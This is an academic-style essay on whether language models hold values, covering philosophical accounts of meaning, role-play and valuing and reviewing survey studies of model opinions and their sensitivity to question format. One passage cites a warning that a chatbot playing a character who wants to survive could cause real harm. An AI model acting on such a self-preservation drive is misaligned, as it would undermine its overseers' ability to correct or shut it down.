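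In *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*, Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025) go further than bibliotechnism, arguing that meaning depends on a speaker's intentions and that models have none of the right kind. In one example, Sita says that a bat is stuck in the window. She believes it is the animal, but everyone else can see it is a piece of sports equipment. Most people would judge that Sita said something false, which suggests that her intention helped fix the meaning of "bat". The advice to the daughter can be ambiguous in the same way. If her mother keeps parking on her lawn, "set boundaries" could also mean putting up a fence. A human adviser would have one meaning in mind, but on this argument nothing in a model determines which meaning is intended.

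For Hattiangadi and Schoubye, a speaker implicitly intends to communicate a thought if having that thought explains what she says, so the intention need not be conscious. They think models lack even implicit intentions. They argue that training teaches a model only to predict tokens, and that chance affects which token it produces. They add that a model encodes "bat" as the same vector, or list of numbers, whether the text is about mammals or cricket.

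The point about vectors is true only of the network's input. As Goldstein and Levinstein explain, each layer updates a token's vector using the tokens before it, so "bat" can have a different vector after "vampire" than after "cricket". Hattiangadi and Schoubye also say that any set of vectors allows many interpretations, but the same seems true of patterns of neurons. By their own definition, a model has implicit attitudes if something inside it corresponds to the right things and explains its output, and experiments can provide evidence about whether one does.

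Goldstein and Levinstein discuss one such experiment, in which researchers trained a language model only on lists of moves from the board game Othello. The researchers then trained probes, classifiers that read a network's internal activity. The probes classified each of the 64 squares as black, white or blank with an error rate of 1.7%. Goldstein and Levinstein see this and similar results as strong evidence that language models represent the world, but a network can represent an Othello board without preferring that either player win.

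Other philosophers think a speaker can refer to things just by belonging to a linguistic community. Matthew Mandelkern and Tal Linzen give the example of Lucy, who reads on an unreliable website that Peano proved the incompleteness of arithmetic. Gödel proved it, but Lucy's false belief is still about Peano, because she got the name from people who use it for him. A model also gets its words from people, so on this view its words might refer in the same way.

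Hattiangadi and Schoubye reply that a speaker borrows a name's reference only if they intend to. Someone who hears "Napoleon" and gives the name to a pet aardvark is no longer talking about the emperor. Mandelkern and Linzen think the necessary intention could be minimal, and they see no clear argument that models can or cannot have it.

If Hattiangadi and Schoubye are right, value detection still works, but the claim that the model put a value forward as its own fails.

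### Role-play

In *Role Play with Large Language Models*, Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds (2023) suggest describing a chatbot as if it were playing a part. *The Persona Selection Model* makes a similar comparison, to an author with a large cast of characters.

Shanahan and colleagues use the game of twenty questions to illustrate how a chatbot can differ from a person. A person thinks of an object and then answers questions about it, but a chatbot may answer without having picked one. If the user regenerates the final answer, the chatbot may name a different object that also fits its earlier answers. Shanahan and colleagues conclude that the network keeps a range of characters open and narrows the range as the conversation goes on.

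On this view, the advice about boundaries is like a line in a play. The character asserts it and may value independence, but this does not show that anything outside the play values it.

The comparison with an actor is weak because an actor who plays a tyrant goes home and is kind to her children, whereas a network has no obvious life outside the performance. If the same helpful assistant appears in nearly every conversation, and its performance includes sending real messages to someone's mother, it is unclear what would make the performance insincere.

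Shanahan and colleagues accept that role-play has real effects, and warn that a chatbot playing a character who wants to survive could do as much harm as a person whose life was in danger. In a later clarification, *Still "Talking About Large Language Models"* (2024), Shanahan says he takes no position on what belief is and meant to urge caution with words like "belief". It makes little sense to ask a simple chatbot whether a pot is full of water, since it cannot go and look. Less caution is needed as developers add cameras, robot bodies and other ways to check and act. By that standard, a coding agent that runs a program and reads the error message calls for less caution than a chatbot that only talks.

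Whether a chatbot can assert anything depends partly on how much assertion requires. In a thin sense, a model asserts whatever it puts forward in its own voice, and the model in the counselling app does this. A more demanding sense adds responsibility, so that people who assert something owe others reasons for it and can be blamed if they were careless. A chatbot can give reasons and retract a claim within a conversation. But it may have no record of its advice a week later, and if the advice was bad, the company that runs the chatbot has something to lose while the chatbot itself does not.

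### Attitudes as the best explanation of behaviour

Lederman and Mahowald define interpretationism as the view that a system has beliefs, desires and intentions if and only if the hypothesis that it has them explains its behaviour well. On this view, the system does not have to be conscious or contain any particular kind of internal state. The best-known defenders of interpretationism are Daniel Dennett and Donald Davidson.

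A good explanation in this sense makes accurate predictions, applies in a wide range of circumstances and is easy to use. Saying that an apple falls because it wants to reach the ground is a poor explanation, because we can't tell when an apple wants that except by seeing it fall. Saying that a friend wants coffee is a better one, because it predicts that she will buy a cup, stop after a few and perhaps want another tomorrow. Predicting her behavior from atomic physics would be more accurate in principle, but nobody could do the calculation.

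Lederman and Mahowald apply this to a model that has read that Lu is a professor of French history. If asked about Lu, the model might write that Lu does research, holds office hours and reads French. The full explanation of these answers involves the model's training data and its weights, the learned numbers that determine how the network responds. It is much easier to say that the model believes Lu is a professor of French history, and this description still predicts much of what it writes.

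Ascribing a value would have to prove useful in the same way. If a model values the daughter's independence, it should let her decide which calls to answer, object when her brother wants help reading her messages, and avoid replacing her mother's orders with its own. If it does none of these things and only recommends boundaries whenever "mother" appears near "stressed", the stock-phrase explanation is better, and an interpretationist would not ascribe the value.

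In *How Should We Interpret Large Language Models?*, DeVita argues that this view, which he calls interpretivism, ascribes mental states to artificial systems too freely. ELIZA, a simple chatbot from the 1960s, struck some of its users as understanding them. Lederman and Mahowald answer that such users would be wrong by the view's own standard, because we can better predict ELIZA's behaviour, including its mistakes, by treating it as a lookup table, which pairs inputs with stored replies.

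Imitation is harder to rule out as an explanation for the values a model's text expresses. *From cacophony to hierarchy* (2026), a paper on assessing consciousness, notes that animals don't acquire the signs of pain by imitating creatures in pain, while language models learn from text written by such creatures. Models also learn from text by people who care about others' independence, so they could pick up the signs of that care by imitation too.

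An interpretationist can reply that children also pick up values by imitation, and that a pattern's origin doesn't matter once the pattern is robust. Imitating a value and holding it also predict different behavior. If a model only imitates, a user who writes like a member of a traditionalist forum should get that forum's advice about obeying one's parents. If the model values independence, it may adapt its tone for this user but should still give much of the same advice it gives others.

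Goldstein and Levinstein are cautious about whether current models hold values. They cite Robert Stalnaker's definition of wanting something as being disposed to act in ways that would bring it about if one's beliefs were true. A system must therefore have both desires and beliefs or neither, and one that only produces text has few obvious ways to act on them. They think the crucial question is whether a model's outputs are stable enough to be best explained as promoting a goal. They find models' behaviour in games suggestive but not decisive.

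### Dispositions and mixed cases

In *A Phenomenal, Dispositional Account of Belief* (2002), Eric Schwitzgebel argues that believing something means having a cluster of dispositions. Someone who believes that her mother's train arrives at six will leave for the station in time, conclude that dinner at five is too early, and feel surprised if the platform is empty. He later extended the approach to other attitudes. Valuing someone's independence might involve being disposed to recommend it, notice threats to it, give something up for it, and feel glad when the person gains it.

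Few people fit such a cluster perfectly. Schwitzgebel describes a professor who sincerely argues that all races are equally intelligent but is surprised whenever a Black student says something clever. He thinks it would be wrong to say simply that she believes in equality or that she doesn't. He also thinks that once we have described how she tends to speak, act and feel, there is no further fact about whether she believes it.

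A model could be a mixed case too. It might defend independence whenever a daughter asks for advice but readily help a father who wants to track his adult daughter's phone. On Schwitzgebel's approach, we should describe when the model does each, rather than insist on a yes or no answer to whether it values independence.

Critics often object that dispositions explain nothing. Molière mocked doctors who said that opium puts people to sleep because it has a sleep-inducing power, and saying that a model recommends independence because it is disposed to seems equally empty. A dispositionalist can answer that valuing independence involves many more dispositions than the one being explained. If we know that a model values independence, we can also predict how it will advise an employee whose boss reads her private email.

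Two systems could still show the same pattern for different reasons, so many philosophers also require the right kind of internal state. According to representationalism, the other tradition that Goldstein and Levinstein consider, a desire is roughly an internal representation that helps produce action in a certain way. The advice to the daughter would then reflect a value only if a representation of something like independence steered it, and not if the model merely assembled it from stock phrases. This is a version of the last claim in the chain, that something in the model explains its behaviour.

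Schwitzgebel's cluster includes feelings, so if a model feels nothing, it can fit the cluster only in part. On his account, how good the fit must be depends on the context and on what the people asking want to know.

### Chalmers's quasi-beliefs and quasi-desires

In *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, Chalmers (2025) says that a system has a "quasi-belief" if we can interpret it as having that belief based on its behaviour, and he defines "quasi-desires" the same way. Interpretationists hold that this is what belief is, but Chalmers uses it only to define a new term. Someone who thinks that real belief requires a soul can therefore still agree that a model quasi-believes that Paris is in France. If the model also quasi-desires to be helpful, we can predict that it will say "France" when asked where Paris is.

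Chalmers admits that even simple systems can have quasi-desires. For example, a robot vacuum cleaner with a map of the flat has a quasi-desire to cover the floor. Congdon (2025), in *On and Contra Chalmers on LLM Interlocutors*, objects that this vocabulary therefore does little to distinguish modern models from ELIZA, and that philosophers must eventually work out whether a quasi-belief is a belief. That is fair, but many practical questions can be answered before then. An engineer, for example, may only need to know whether a model quasi-desires to message the mother without asking the daughter.

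A more damaging objection is that models are too unstable to have even quasi-desires. It resembles what *Deflating Deflationism* (2025) calls the "robustness strategy", which argues that a model's humanlike behaviour gives no reason to believe in a mind because that behaviour is not robust. Chalmers replies that interpretation needs only a core of consistency. A model that behaves inconsistently on some subject may lack quasi-beliefs about it and still have plenty of others. He thinks current models have a reasonably large core.

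People are not fully consistent either. Lederman and Mahowald mention speech errors and invented memories, which nobody takes as proof that people have no beliefs. They add that even a fabrication can fit with having beliefs. For example, a model that claims without evidence that Lu teaches at Harvard may well go on to place Lu's office in Cambridge. But if its further answers about Lu were radically inconsistent, the hypothesis that it had beliefs about Lu would stop being useful. If its answers on every subject were this inconsistent, an interpretationist would say that it had no beliefs at all.

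The appeal to a consistent core works less well for values than for facts. A model will say that Paris is in France under almost any instructions, but Congdon points out that telling it to act as a villain inverts its apparent beliefs and desires at once. He thinks that rather few preferences persist across a whole model, as the Claude models' support for animal welfare does. Consistent answers about geography do not show that a model has consistent values, so researchers have to test its values separately.

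### Valuing as more than wanting

Most of these accounts were built for belief and desire, and people want many things that they don't value. David Lewis, in *Dispositional Theories of Value* (1989), argues that to value something is to desire to desire it. He describes an addict who craves a high but doesn't value it, because he hates the craving and wants to be rid of it. Conversely, the daughter may value patience with her mother even when she has no desire to pick up the phone.

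For Lewis, then, a model would value independence only if it favoured both independence and being a model that favours independence. Researchers could test for the second preference by letting the model choose between changes to its own training, some of which would weaken its tendency to favour independence. If the model only wrote that it was glad to care about independence, that would be weak evidence, for the same reason as its other self-descriptions.

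In *Freedom of the Will and the Concept of a Person* (1971), Harry Frankfurt focuses on which desire a person wants to act on. An unwilling addict, for example, wants to act on his desire to stay clean, not his desire for the drug. Frankfurt uses the word "wanton" for a creature that has no such preferences and just follows its strongest desire. A model that went along with whatever its latest prompt suggested would be much like a wanton, even if each of its replies sounded principled.

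Gary Watson objected that desires about desires are still only desires. It is unclear why the wish to be rid of a craving should represent the addict better than the craving does, and adding a third level of desire raises the same question again. Frankfurt later answered that what matters is whether the person is wholehearted, so that further reflection would not change their mind. This suggests testing a model by giving it repeated chances to reconsider. But a rigid habit might also survive repeated reconsideration, so the test would have to give the model good reasons to change and check whether it responds to them.

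In *Valuing* (2010), Samuel Scheffler treats valuing as a combination of several things. On his account, an aunt who values her niece's independence believes that it is worthwhile. She is prone to certain emotions about it, such as relief when her niece moves out and anger when her niece's mother opens the niece's letters, and she regards those emotions as fitting. She also treats facts about her niece's independence as reasons when she decides what to do.

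The bundle explains how someone can think something is valuable without valuing it personally. Most people would agree that birdwatching is worthwhile, but few get up early to do it. Chatbots are an extreme case, since they can explain what is worthwhile about almost anything.

Scheffler holds that people who value something must be susceptible to certain emotions about it, but they need not be feeling those emotions at the time. A judge who stays perfectly calm meets this condition for valuing impartiality if a rigged trial would make her indignant.

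A system that only produces text could show much of this without anyone settling whether it is conscious. Researchers can check whether it brings up the opened letters when nobody has asked about privacy, and whether that changes its recommendation. They can also check whether it protects the daughter's choice when doing so has a downside for it, such as a poor rating from the user, and which changes to itself it would choose. It could even have internal states that serve some of the functions of anger, such as directing its processing towards a threat, without experiencing anything.

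A model's text cannot establish that it feels anything. If the emotions in Scheffler's account of valuing have to be felt, anyone who thinks that models are not conscious should conclude that they don't value things in his full sense. But a system can hold a value without feeling it, as long as the value belongs to the system and helps explain its behaviour.

### What could hold the value

When a chatbot advises the daughter, the value it expresses might belong to the single conversation, to the persona, or to the weights, which stay fixed while people use the model.

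In Congdon's account, Chalmers identifies whoever the user is talking to with the conversation, understood as a "thread", a series of processing steps that each receive the conversation so far from the step before. The weights are a poor candidate because they are only numbers until a computer runs them. A particular computer is also a poor candidate, because each one handles many conversations and a single conversation can move between several. A virtual copy of the model, running on different machines over time, is more promising, but a company can switch models in the middle of a conversation, and this doesn't seem to destroy whoever the user was talking to.

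Jonathan Birch thinks the lasting conversation partner is an illusion. In a passage that *Are LLMs persisting interlocutors?* quotes, he imagines a patient who sees a different doctor at every appointment. Each doctor gets a full transcript of the previous visits, but that does not make them the same doctor. The essay replies that doctors have different brains and lives, while each step in a thread uses the same weights and the same text. It also borrows Chalmers's example of an online shopping cart, which people regard as one real cart even though it runs on several machines around the world.

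The reply draws on Derek Parfit's view that what matters in survival is continuity of memory, intention and character, whatever happens to the body. But it doesn't cover the case in which a company switches models halfway through a conversation, which Chalmers wants to count as one thread. In that case the second doctor does have a different brain. Congdon imagines two models that alternate token by token, and he expects the text to stay coherent. If he is right, coherent text doesn't guarantee that a single model wrote it.

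A commenter on pauldfr's blog also favours attributing beliefs and desires to individual conversations. The commenter worries that much talk of personas and role-play comes from looking for a single set of beliefs and desires for the whole model, when different conversations have different ones.

People mostly hold their values in the background, so someone still values her friends while she is asleep. Goldstein and Levinstein suggest that a model's weights store such standing representations, while its activity during a conversation corresponds to what is currently on a person's mind. A persona can also last from one conversation to the next, and Marks and colleagues find it sensible to ascribe values to the Assistant character rather than to the network.

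What counts as an inconsistency depends on whether the value is attributed to the weights, the default persona or a single conversation. Suppose that researchers put the daughter's complaint to a model in 1,000 new conversations. It recommends boundaries in 700 and patience in 300, and it defends its advice each time through ten follow-up questions. The split is evidence against a settled preference in the weights or the default persona, but not against one held within a single conversation, because the model's advice stayed the same throughout each one.

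Now suppose the model recommends boundaries all 1,000 times but drops the advice as soon as the user sounds doubtful. No single conversation shows a firm preference for boundaries, but the persona consistently suggests them and then gives in. This pattern looks more like a preference for agreement than a commitment to independence.

In another case, the model always recommends boundaries as the default assistant and always recommends obedience when a system prompt has it play a strict grandmother. This is evidence against the weights holding the value, because the same weights produced both answers. The assistant could still hold it, because the grandmother is a different character.

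Choosing a smaller bearer makes consistency easier to find but also less useful. A conversation of four messages leaves little room for contradiction, and a value that exists only in one daughter's conversation doesn't help predict how the model will respond to the next daughter. An agent that works on a single task for days is an exception, because its one thread includes many situations. For most chatbots, the persona under specified conditions seems the best candidate for holding a value, though the weights are a better candidate when a preference survives changes of persona. Researchers should choose the bearer before they run the test, because otherwise they can explain away any inconsistency by attributing the value to a smaller bearer.

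### Evidence for and against a held value

The table lists what each account would count for and against the claim that the default assistant persona values the daughter's independence.

| Account | Evidence for | Evidence against |
|---|---|---|
| Borrowed meaning | None from ordinary advice; novel reference that no human intention explains would suggest that the model has attitudes of its own | Everything the model writes takes its meaning from human authors |
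| Missing intentions | An internal state that represents independence and explains the model's choice of words | Only statistical links between tokens explain the choice of words |
| Role-play | The preference persists in every character the model plays, which would suggest that it is more than part of a role | The preference disappears when the character changes |
| Interpretationism | The value predicts advice and actions in new cases better than other explanations do | Stock phrases, imitation or agreement with the user predict them better |
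| Dispositional account | A broad pattern of recommending, noticing and defending independence, ideally with feelings to match | The pattern is limited to one topic or wording |
| Representationalism | A representation of independence inside the network steers what the model does | The same behaviour occurs without such a representation |
| Quasi-desires | A consistent core of behaviour that one can interpret as wanting independence; this supports only a quasi-value | Behaviour on this subject is too contradictory to interpret |
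| Lewis: desiring to desire | The model chooses to keep the preference when it could lose it | The model is indifferent to losing it, or would rather be rid of it |
| Frankfurt: endorsing one's motives | The model acts on the preference under pressure and still endorses it after reconsidering | The model follows whatever the latest prompt suggests |
| Scheffler: belief, emotion and reasons | The model treats threats to independence as reasons without a reminder, and has emotions that it regards as fitting | The model praises independence but never lets it affect a decision, or has no emotions |

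## Surveys of model values and how answers depend on the question's form

On most accounts of valuing, a system that holds a value should show a stable pattern in what it says or does. An easy way to look for such a pattern is to give the model a questionnaire written for people. Researchers can then ask every model the same questions and compare the answers with the thousands that pollsters have already collected from people.

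### How a model takes a survey

A survey question, or item, usually comes with an answer scale. For instance, interviewers for the World Values Survey ask people around the world whether employers should favour citizens over immigrants when jobs are scarce, with options from "agree strongly" to "disagree strongly". Researchers paste the item and its options into a prompt, often with an instruction to reply with one option only.

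Researchers can let the model write a reply and have a program extract the chosen option. If the model declines or answers with an essay, the program has nothing to extract, and researchers have to drop the reply or press the model harder for an answer. Because a model's replies vary by chance, researchers often ask the same question many times and average the results.

The other method measures the probability of each answer instead of having the model write one. In *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?*, Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues (2023) end the prompt where the answer letter should come and record the probability that the model gives each letter as the next token. Suppose A, B, C and D get 6%, 30%, 12% and 12%, and the other 40% goes to tokens such as the "I" of "I don't have opinions". The researchers ignore that 40% and rescale the rest to 10%, 50%, 20% and 20%. A single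 query gives a full distribution of answers, but the method assigns opinions even to a model that would nearly always decline to answer in a conversation.

To compare this distribution with people's answers, Santurkar and colleagues work out how much probability would have to move along the scale, and how far, to turn one into the other. For a question with four options:

similarity = 1 − distance / 3

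The 3 is the number of steps from one end of the scale to the other. If everyone in a country answered "a great deal", a model that always picked the next option along would score 0.67, and one that always picked the option at the opposite end would score 0.

The two distributions differ in kind, though. If 60% of Americans agree with a statement, most of them will presumably still agree tomorrow, but a model that gives "agree" a probability of 60% may agree in one conversation and disagree in the next.

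### The early surveys

Santurkar and colleagues put 1,498 questions from US opinion polls to nine models. On most topics, the models' answers differed from the general public's about as much as Democrats' and Republicans' answers on climate change differ from each other. Models that developers had tuned on human feedback differed more from the public than untuned ones did, and their answers were closer to those of liberal, educated and wealthy people. One tuned model, OpenAI's text-davinci-003, gave Joe Biden an approval rating above 99%. But even generally liberal models expressed conservative views on religion. The researchers use the phrase "LM opinions" for brevity and don't think models have opinions of their own.

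Durmus, Nguyen and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Measuring the Representation of Subjective Global Opinions in Language Models*, put 2,556 questions from international surveys to one of Anthropic's models. Its answers were most like those of people in the United States, Canada, Australia and parts of Europe and South America, but they were far more one-sided than people's. When asked to choose between a good democracy and a strong economy, the model gave the economy a probability of 1.35%, while 41% of Americans and 83% of Russians chose it.

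When the prompt asked how someone from Russia would respond, the model's answers shifted toward those of Russians but went too far. The model called sex between unmarried adults morally unacceptable 73.9% of the time, while about 31% of Russians do. Asking the questions in Russian did not bring its answers closer to those of Russians. Durmus and colleagues warn that these surveys were not designed for models, which limits their validity.

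Models' answers may not depend on the survey questions at all. In *Questioning the Survey Responses of Large Language Models*, Dominguez-Olmedo, Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023) gave 43 models 25 questions from a US census survey. Every model favored some answers because of their letter, especially "A". The researchers removed this bias by averaging each model's responses over many different answer orders. The models without post-training then gave nearly equal probability to every answer. Instruction-tuned models varied more between questions, but their answers were still more evenly spread than those of any human population in the comparison.

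Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues found that models had no steady answers to census questions or to the opinion surveys that earlier studies had used. The census result is unsurprising for questions such as whether the model gave birth in the past year, but the opinion survey result affects how those earlier studies should be read. A model that answers at random will look most similar to whichever group is most evenly divided, so a high similarity score doesn't necessarily mean that the model has absorbed that group's views.

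In *Political Compass or Spinning Arrow?*, Röttger, Hofmann and colleagues (2024) examined how researchers get answers from models, using the Political Compass Test, a popular quiz of 62 statements with no neutral option. They found that 10 of the 12 earlier studies that gave models this test had instructed the model that it had to pick a side. When they left that instruction out, four of their ten models never gave a usable answer, and even the model that answered most often gave no usable answer to about a quarter of the statements. In a sample of the unusable replies, 95% stressed that the model could not express an opinion, and 63% argued for both sides.

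Some models took a side when the prompt added that the user would otherwise lose their job, but the two versions of GPT-4 almost never did. Röttger and colleagues object that the side a model takes when forced is a poor basis for conclusions about the model. One could equally argue that refusing to take sides was GPT-4's most stable behavior in this test, and that a scoring rule that ignores refusals discards the best evidence of a disposition.

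They then compared multiple-choice answers with short texts, such as blog posts, in which two of the models had to take a clear stance. On 19 of the quiz's 62 statements, GPT-3.5 mostly agreed in the multiple-choice format but mostly disagreed in the texts. Mistral 7B did the same on 23. Neither model switched from disagreement to agreement on any statement, so much of the difference may come from a general habit of agreeing in one format or disagreeing in the other.

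### Changes that should not matter

Researchers test whether an answer depends on a question's form by asking the question twice with one thing changed. *Do LLMs exhibit human-like response biases?* (2023) describes several such changes, including reversing the order of the options, removing the middle option and scrambling letters inside words. Some of these changes also affect people's answers, so the useful thing to measure is the size of the effect.

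The order of the options has a very large effect on some models' answers. *Beyond Marginal Distributions* (2026) reversed the order for half of the answers from a model with about 3.5 billion parameters, which is small by current standards. The average answer differed between the two orders by about 0.20 on a scale from 0 to 1, because the model favoured options near the end of the list. Using both orders equally often, as this study did, cancels the bias out of the average but doesn't make any single answer more meaningful.

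Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Randomness, Not Representation*, tested five much larger models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. They asked whether "cultural alignment", or how closely a model's answers resemble those of a particular culture, is a property of the model or a product of the test. They took 180 questions from Durmus and colleagues' collection, reversed the scale, and varied whether the model had to reply with a number or with the text of an option. These changes often moved the answers by more than the standard deviation between countries, which is 0.114 on a scale from 0 to 1.

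The comparison makes the models look somewhat worse than they are. A shift of 0.114 is only about a third of a step on a four-point scale. National averages differ so little because each one combines many people's answers, and their disagreements mostly cancel out. Still, a claim that a model is closer to Germany than to Nigeria depends on differences of this size, so reversing the scale could change the result.

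Khan and colleagues also had the models judge pairs of cover letters that differed in cultural tone, for example one individualist and one collectivist. When the models had to write a reason before giving a rating, their preferences changed significantly on three of six cultural dimensions. Their attitudes to hierarchy, however, changed little under most of the variations tested.

The answer scale mattered most in a test of how GPT-4o values human lives. An earlier study by Mazeika and colleagues had made the model choose between saving people from different countries and inferred that it valued some nationalities above others. Khan and colleagues also found a ranking of countries when they used a four-point scale without a midpoint, but when they added a neutral option, the model chose it in 100% of the comparisons. They conclude that the forced choice produced the ranking. That is plausible,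 but a model with a slight bias could also choose "no preference" because it is obviously the acceptable answer. In that case, the forced choice would reveal a bias that the neutral option lets the model avoid expressing.

A model that gives the same answers each time a questionnaire is repeated may still change them when the prompt is slightly altered. In *Investigating Value-Reasoning Reliability in Small Large Language Models*, Du, Sun and colleagues (2025) gave four small models a 40-item version of Schwartz's portrait questionnaire ten times. Mistral 7B gave the same answer to every item all ten times, while GLM4-9B changed its answer at least once on every item. But after small changes to the prompts, Mistral kept only 20.51% of its original answers.

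The same four models generally changed their answers less often when they had to choose between two actions in a described situation. Du and colleagues suspect that this is partly because the models had two options instead of six. If so, the drop does not necessarily mean that a model's values are clearer in concrete cases.

Robustness to rewording is a virtue only if the model still responds to changes in meaning. In *Large Language Models Do Not Simulate Human Psychology*, Schröder, Morgenroth and colleagues (2025) made slight edits that greatly changed what a question meant. The models' answers then differed notably from people's, even for a model fine-tuned on data from psychology experiments.

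A model can evidently have a firm general political leaning and still answer particular questions unreliably. Across ten minor rewordings of the Political Compass instructions, GPT-3.5 gave contradictory answers to 23 of the 62 statements and Mistral 7B to 14. Their overall scores moved by more than the distance between Joe Biden and Donald Trump on the same test, but both models always landed in the left-libertarian quarter of the chart. *Political Ideology Shifts in Large Language Models* (2025) cites similar evidence that models lean in the same political direction across different questionnaires. Röttger and colleagues thought that later models might well be more stable.

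### When Schwartz's circle appears

A value profile can also be internally coherent or incoherent. In tests by Rozen and colleagues, models' answers fit Schwartz's circle much more closely when the prompt gave them a value to emphasise, partly because of how the researchers measured the fit.

Researchers calculated how strongly each of 19 values correlated with every other across 300 questionnaires completed by a model, and drew a map that placed strongly correlated values close together. They then measured how much this map differed from one based on the answers of 53,472 people, with 0 meaning a perfect fit. With plain instructions, the difference ranged from 0.42 to 0.92. When the prompt named a value, such as protecting the natural environment, it fell to between 0.10 and 0.23. When the prompt gave the model only a name, or an age, gender, job and hobby, the difference was usually between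 those two ranges.

The poor fit under plain instructions is weaker evidence against stable values than it looks. Correlations between values depend on differences between respondents, but a model given the same prompt 300 times is more like one respondent than 300, and Rozen and colleagues report that the answers varied very little. One person who filled in the questionnaire 300 times would probably not reproduce the circle either, because the copies would differ only through slips and changes of mood.

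Two other findings are stronger evidence against a coherent default profile in these models. With plain instructions, the models answered inconsistently on items that measure the same value. GPT-4 also ranked obeying rules first of the 19 values, compared with 16th for people on average, and caring for people close to oneself 18th, compared with first.

The answers fit the circle well because, when the prompt named a value, the models gave that value the highest score, its neighbours on the circle slightly lower scores, and distant values the lowest. If the prompts together cover the whole circle, the combined answers will reproduce it. This shows that the models have learned which values go together in people and can apply that pattern consistently to a character. It does not show which values the models themselves hold, just as playing both a rebel and a judge convincingly does not show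 which of them an actor resembles.

### Zhang and colleagues' survey of 106 models

The largest of these surveys, by Zhang and colleagues, draws the strongest conclusion. They placed each of 242 items from the World Values Survey in 625 situations, which combined five levels each of economic pressure, social norms, community risk and social hierarchy. This came to about 150,000 queries for each of 23 closed and 83 open models. They kept the spread of each model's answers across situations instead of reducing the answers to a single profile.

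They linked each survey item to one or more of Schwartz's ten values and averaged the answers for each value. They scored the human respondents the same way, which placed people and models in the same ten-dimensional space. The people fell into five types, the largest being the "Curious Idealist" (37.1% of respondents) and the smallest the "Dynamic Challenger" (10.5%), which scored very high on stimulation, power and self-direction.

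On the study's measure of distance, no two countries were more than 0.484 apart, but most models were further than that from even the closest country. Nearly all of the gap came from a difference in average position. Zhang and colleagues use the term "value crystallization" for models settling into a narrow, idealised core unlike any human population. The table gives their results for some of the models. For comparison, the average distance between people is 0.527.

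| Model | Spread of answers | Distance from the human average | Nearest human type |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.128 | 1.505 | Conventional Authority |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.095 | 1.138 | Dynamic Challenger |
| GPT-5 | 0.150 | 0.974 | Dynamic Challenger |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.079 | 0.764 | Quiet Conformist |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.453 | 0.643 | Dynamic Challenger |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.480 | 0.608 | Conventional Authority |
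| Doubao 1.5 | 0.221 | 0.536 | Conventional Authority |
| Hunyuan 7B | 0.181 | 0.410 | Conventional Authority |

The models cluster less tightly than the word "crystallization" suggests. Doubao is about as far from the human average as people are from each other, and Hunyuan 7B is closer to that average. Nine of the 12 closed models listed in the paper are nearest to the Dynamic Challenger, but six of those nine come from OpenAI. Only one of the ten open models listed is nearest to the Dynamic Challenger.

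The models also differ greatly in spread, which is how much their answers vary across situations. The answers of the two Claude models varied several times as much as those of most GPT models. Zhang and colleagues describe low spread as a mark of the most capable closed models, but the average they report is higher for closed models (0.159) than for open ones (0.110). The true gap is probably wider, since the 12 closed models in their table average 0.186. A wide spread could mean either that a model has no settled values or that it takes circumstances into account, as a good adviser would.

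Eleven of 21 representative models varied less than any nation did, but this doesn't show that models are less diverse than people. The figure for nations measures differences between individuals, while the figure for models measures how one model's answers change with the prompt. One Norwegian answering in 625 situations would presumably also vary less than Norway does.

### Whether the cluster shows held values

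The argument for an inner core begins with the emoji task, in which two models often repeated a wrong answer. Zhang and colleagues interpret this as "rigidity", a pull towards particular stances that persists across prompts and resists correction. But a consistent mistake need not express a preference, just as someone who always misspells "accommodate" does not value the misspelling. A model may choose the wrong emoji because the message is ambiguous, or because the most common emoji is a safe guess.

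Emoji errors could be evidence of a value if they tended in one direction. For example, a preference for kindness would be a reasonable explanation if a model kept choosing a warm emoji where the writer had used a sarcastic one, and also softened sarcasm when it summarised or translated. The gap between consistency and accuracy does not show whether the errors tend in any direction.

The study's later experiments are also hard to reconcile with rigidity. Zhang and colleagues tried to shift each of the ten values in two small models, and counted a shift as successful if it was comparable to the differences between countries. When they checked the results on separate data, changing the prompt alone produced a successful shift in 17 of the 20 combinations of model and value. Tradition was the only value that it failed to shift in both models.

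The cluster's position depends heavily on the scoring. Five language models decided which values each survey item measures. All five linked the question about how important friends are in one's life to stimulation (seeking excitement) and conformity, which are in opposing regions of Schwartz's circle, although benevolence seems a more natural choice. A model that says friends are very important therefore scores higher on stimulation. Stimulation is the top value for nine of the 12 closed models in the table, which is odd for assistants trained to be careful and helpful.

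Researchers who use Schwartz's theory normally subtract each respondent's average score, as Rozen and colleagues did, because some people give high ratings to everything. Zhang and colleagues describe no such step in their scoring. One of their human types, the "Quiet Conformist", scores low on all ten values, which may only mean that these people use the lower part of the scale. Similarly, a model that tends to give favourable answers would score far from the human average whatever it valued.

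Other surveys place models differently relative to people. In the study by Rozen and colleagues, most models ranked the values in roughly the same order as people do. *An Evaluation of Cultural Value Alignment in LLM* (2025), which had models answer for different countries, found that all the answers bunched near the middle of the scale, far from the real survey data. *Large Language Models as Psychological Simulators* (2025) also notes that models often miss the diversity of human answers. The finding that models vary too little therefore seems fairly robust, but how their answers compare with people's depends on the questionnaire and the prompt.

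If a better scoring method still found a tight cluster, the most obvious explanation would be shared training. Developers train their models on similar text and then reward the kinds of answers that people approve of. Zhang and colleagues suggest this explanation, and report that the answers of newer models, and of models after instruction tuning, lie closer together. The near-unanimous approval of Biden in text-davinci-003 also fits. But Durmus and colleagues found that the amount of feedback training had no strong effect on whose opinions their model resembled, which is some evidence against a simple version of this explanation.

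A model trained to give approved answers may still hold the values it expresses, just as children can hold values they learned by imitation. But the training could have produced either a preference that guides the model in many kinds of situations or a narrower habit of giving respectable answers to questions that look like a survey. Either would produce the same cluster of survey answers. Surveying more models doesn't help distinguish the two, because models with similar training don't provide independent evidence. Distinguishing them would require observing what models do when nobody is asking about their values, which survey scores may or may not predict.

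### Why a stable average can predict so little

Suppose researchers score many models' answers on self-direction in many situations. The scores vary partly because some models' answers favour independence more than others' across situations. They also vary because models respond differently to particular situations. For example, one model's answers may support independence in conflicts with employers, while another's support it in conflicts with parents. The rest is residual variation, such as chance differences between runs. For illustration, let the three variances be 0.20, 0.35 and 0.20, in that order.

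If a certain wording raises every model's score by the same amount, it has no effect on how the models compare with each other, so it drops out. The reliability of such comparisons is then:

coefficient = 0.20 / (0.20 + (0.35 + 0.20) / number of situations)

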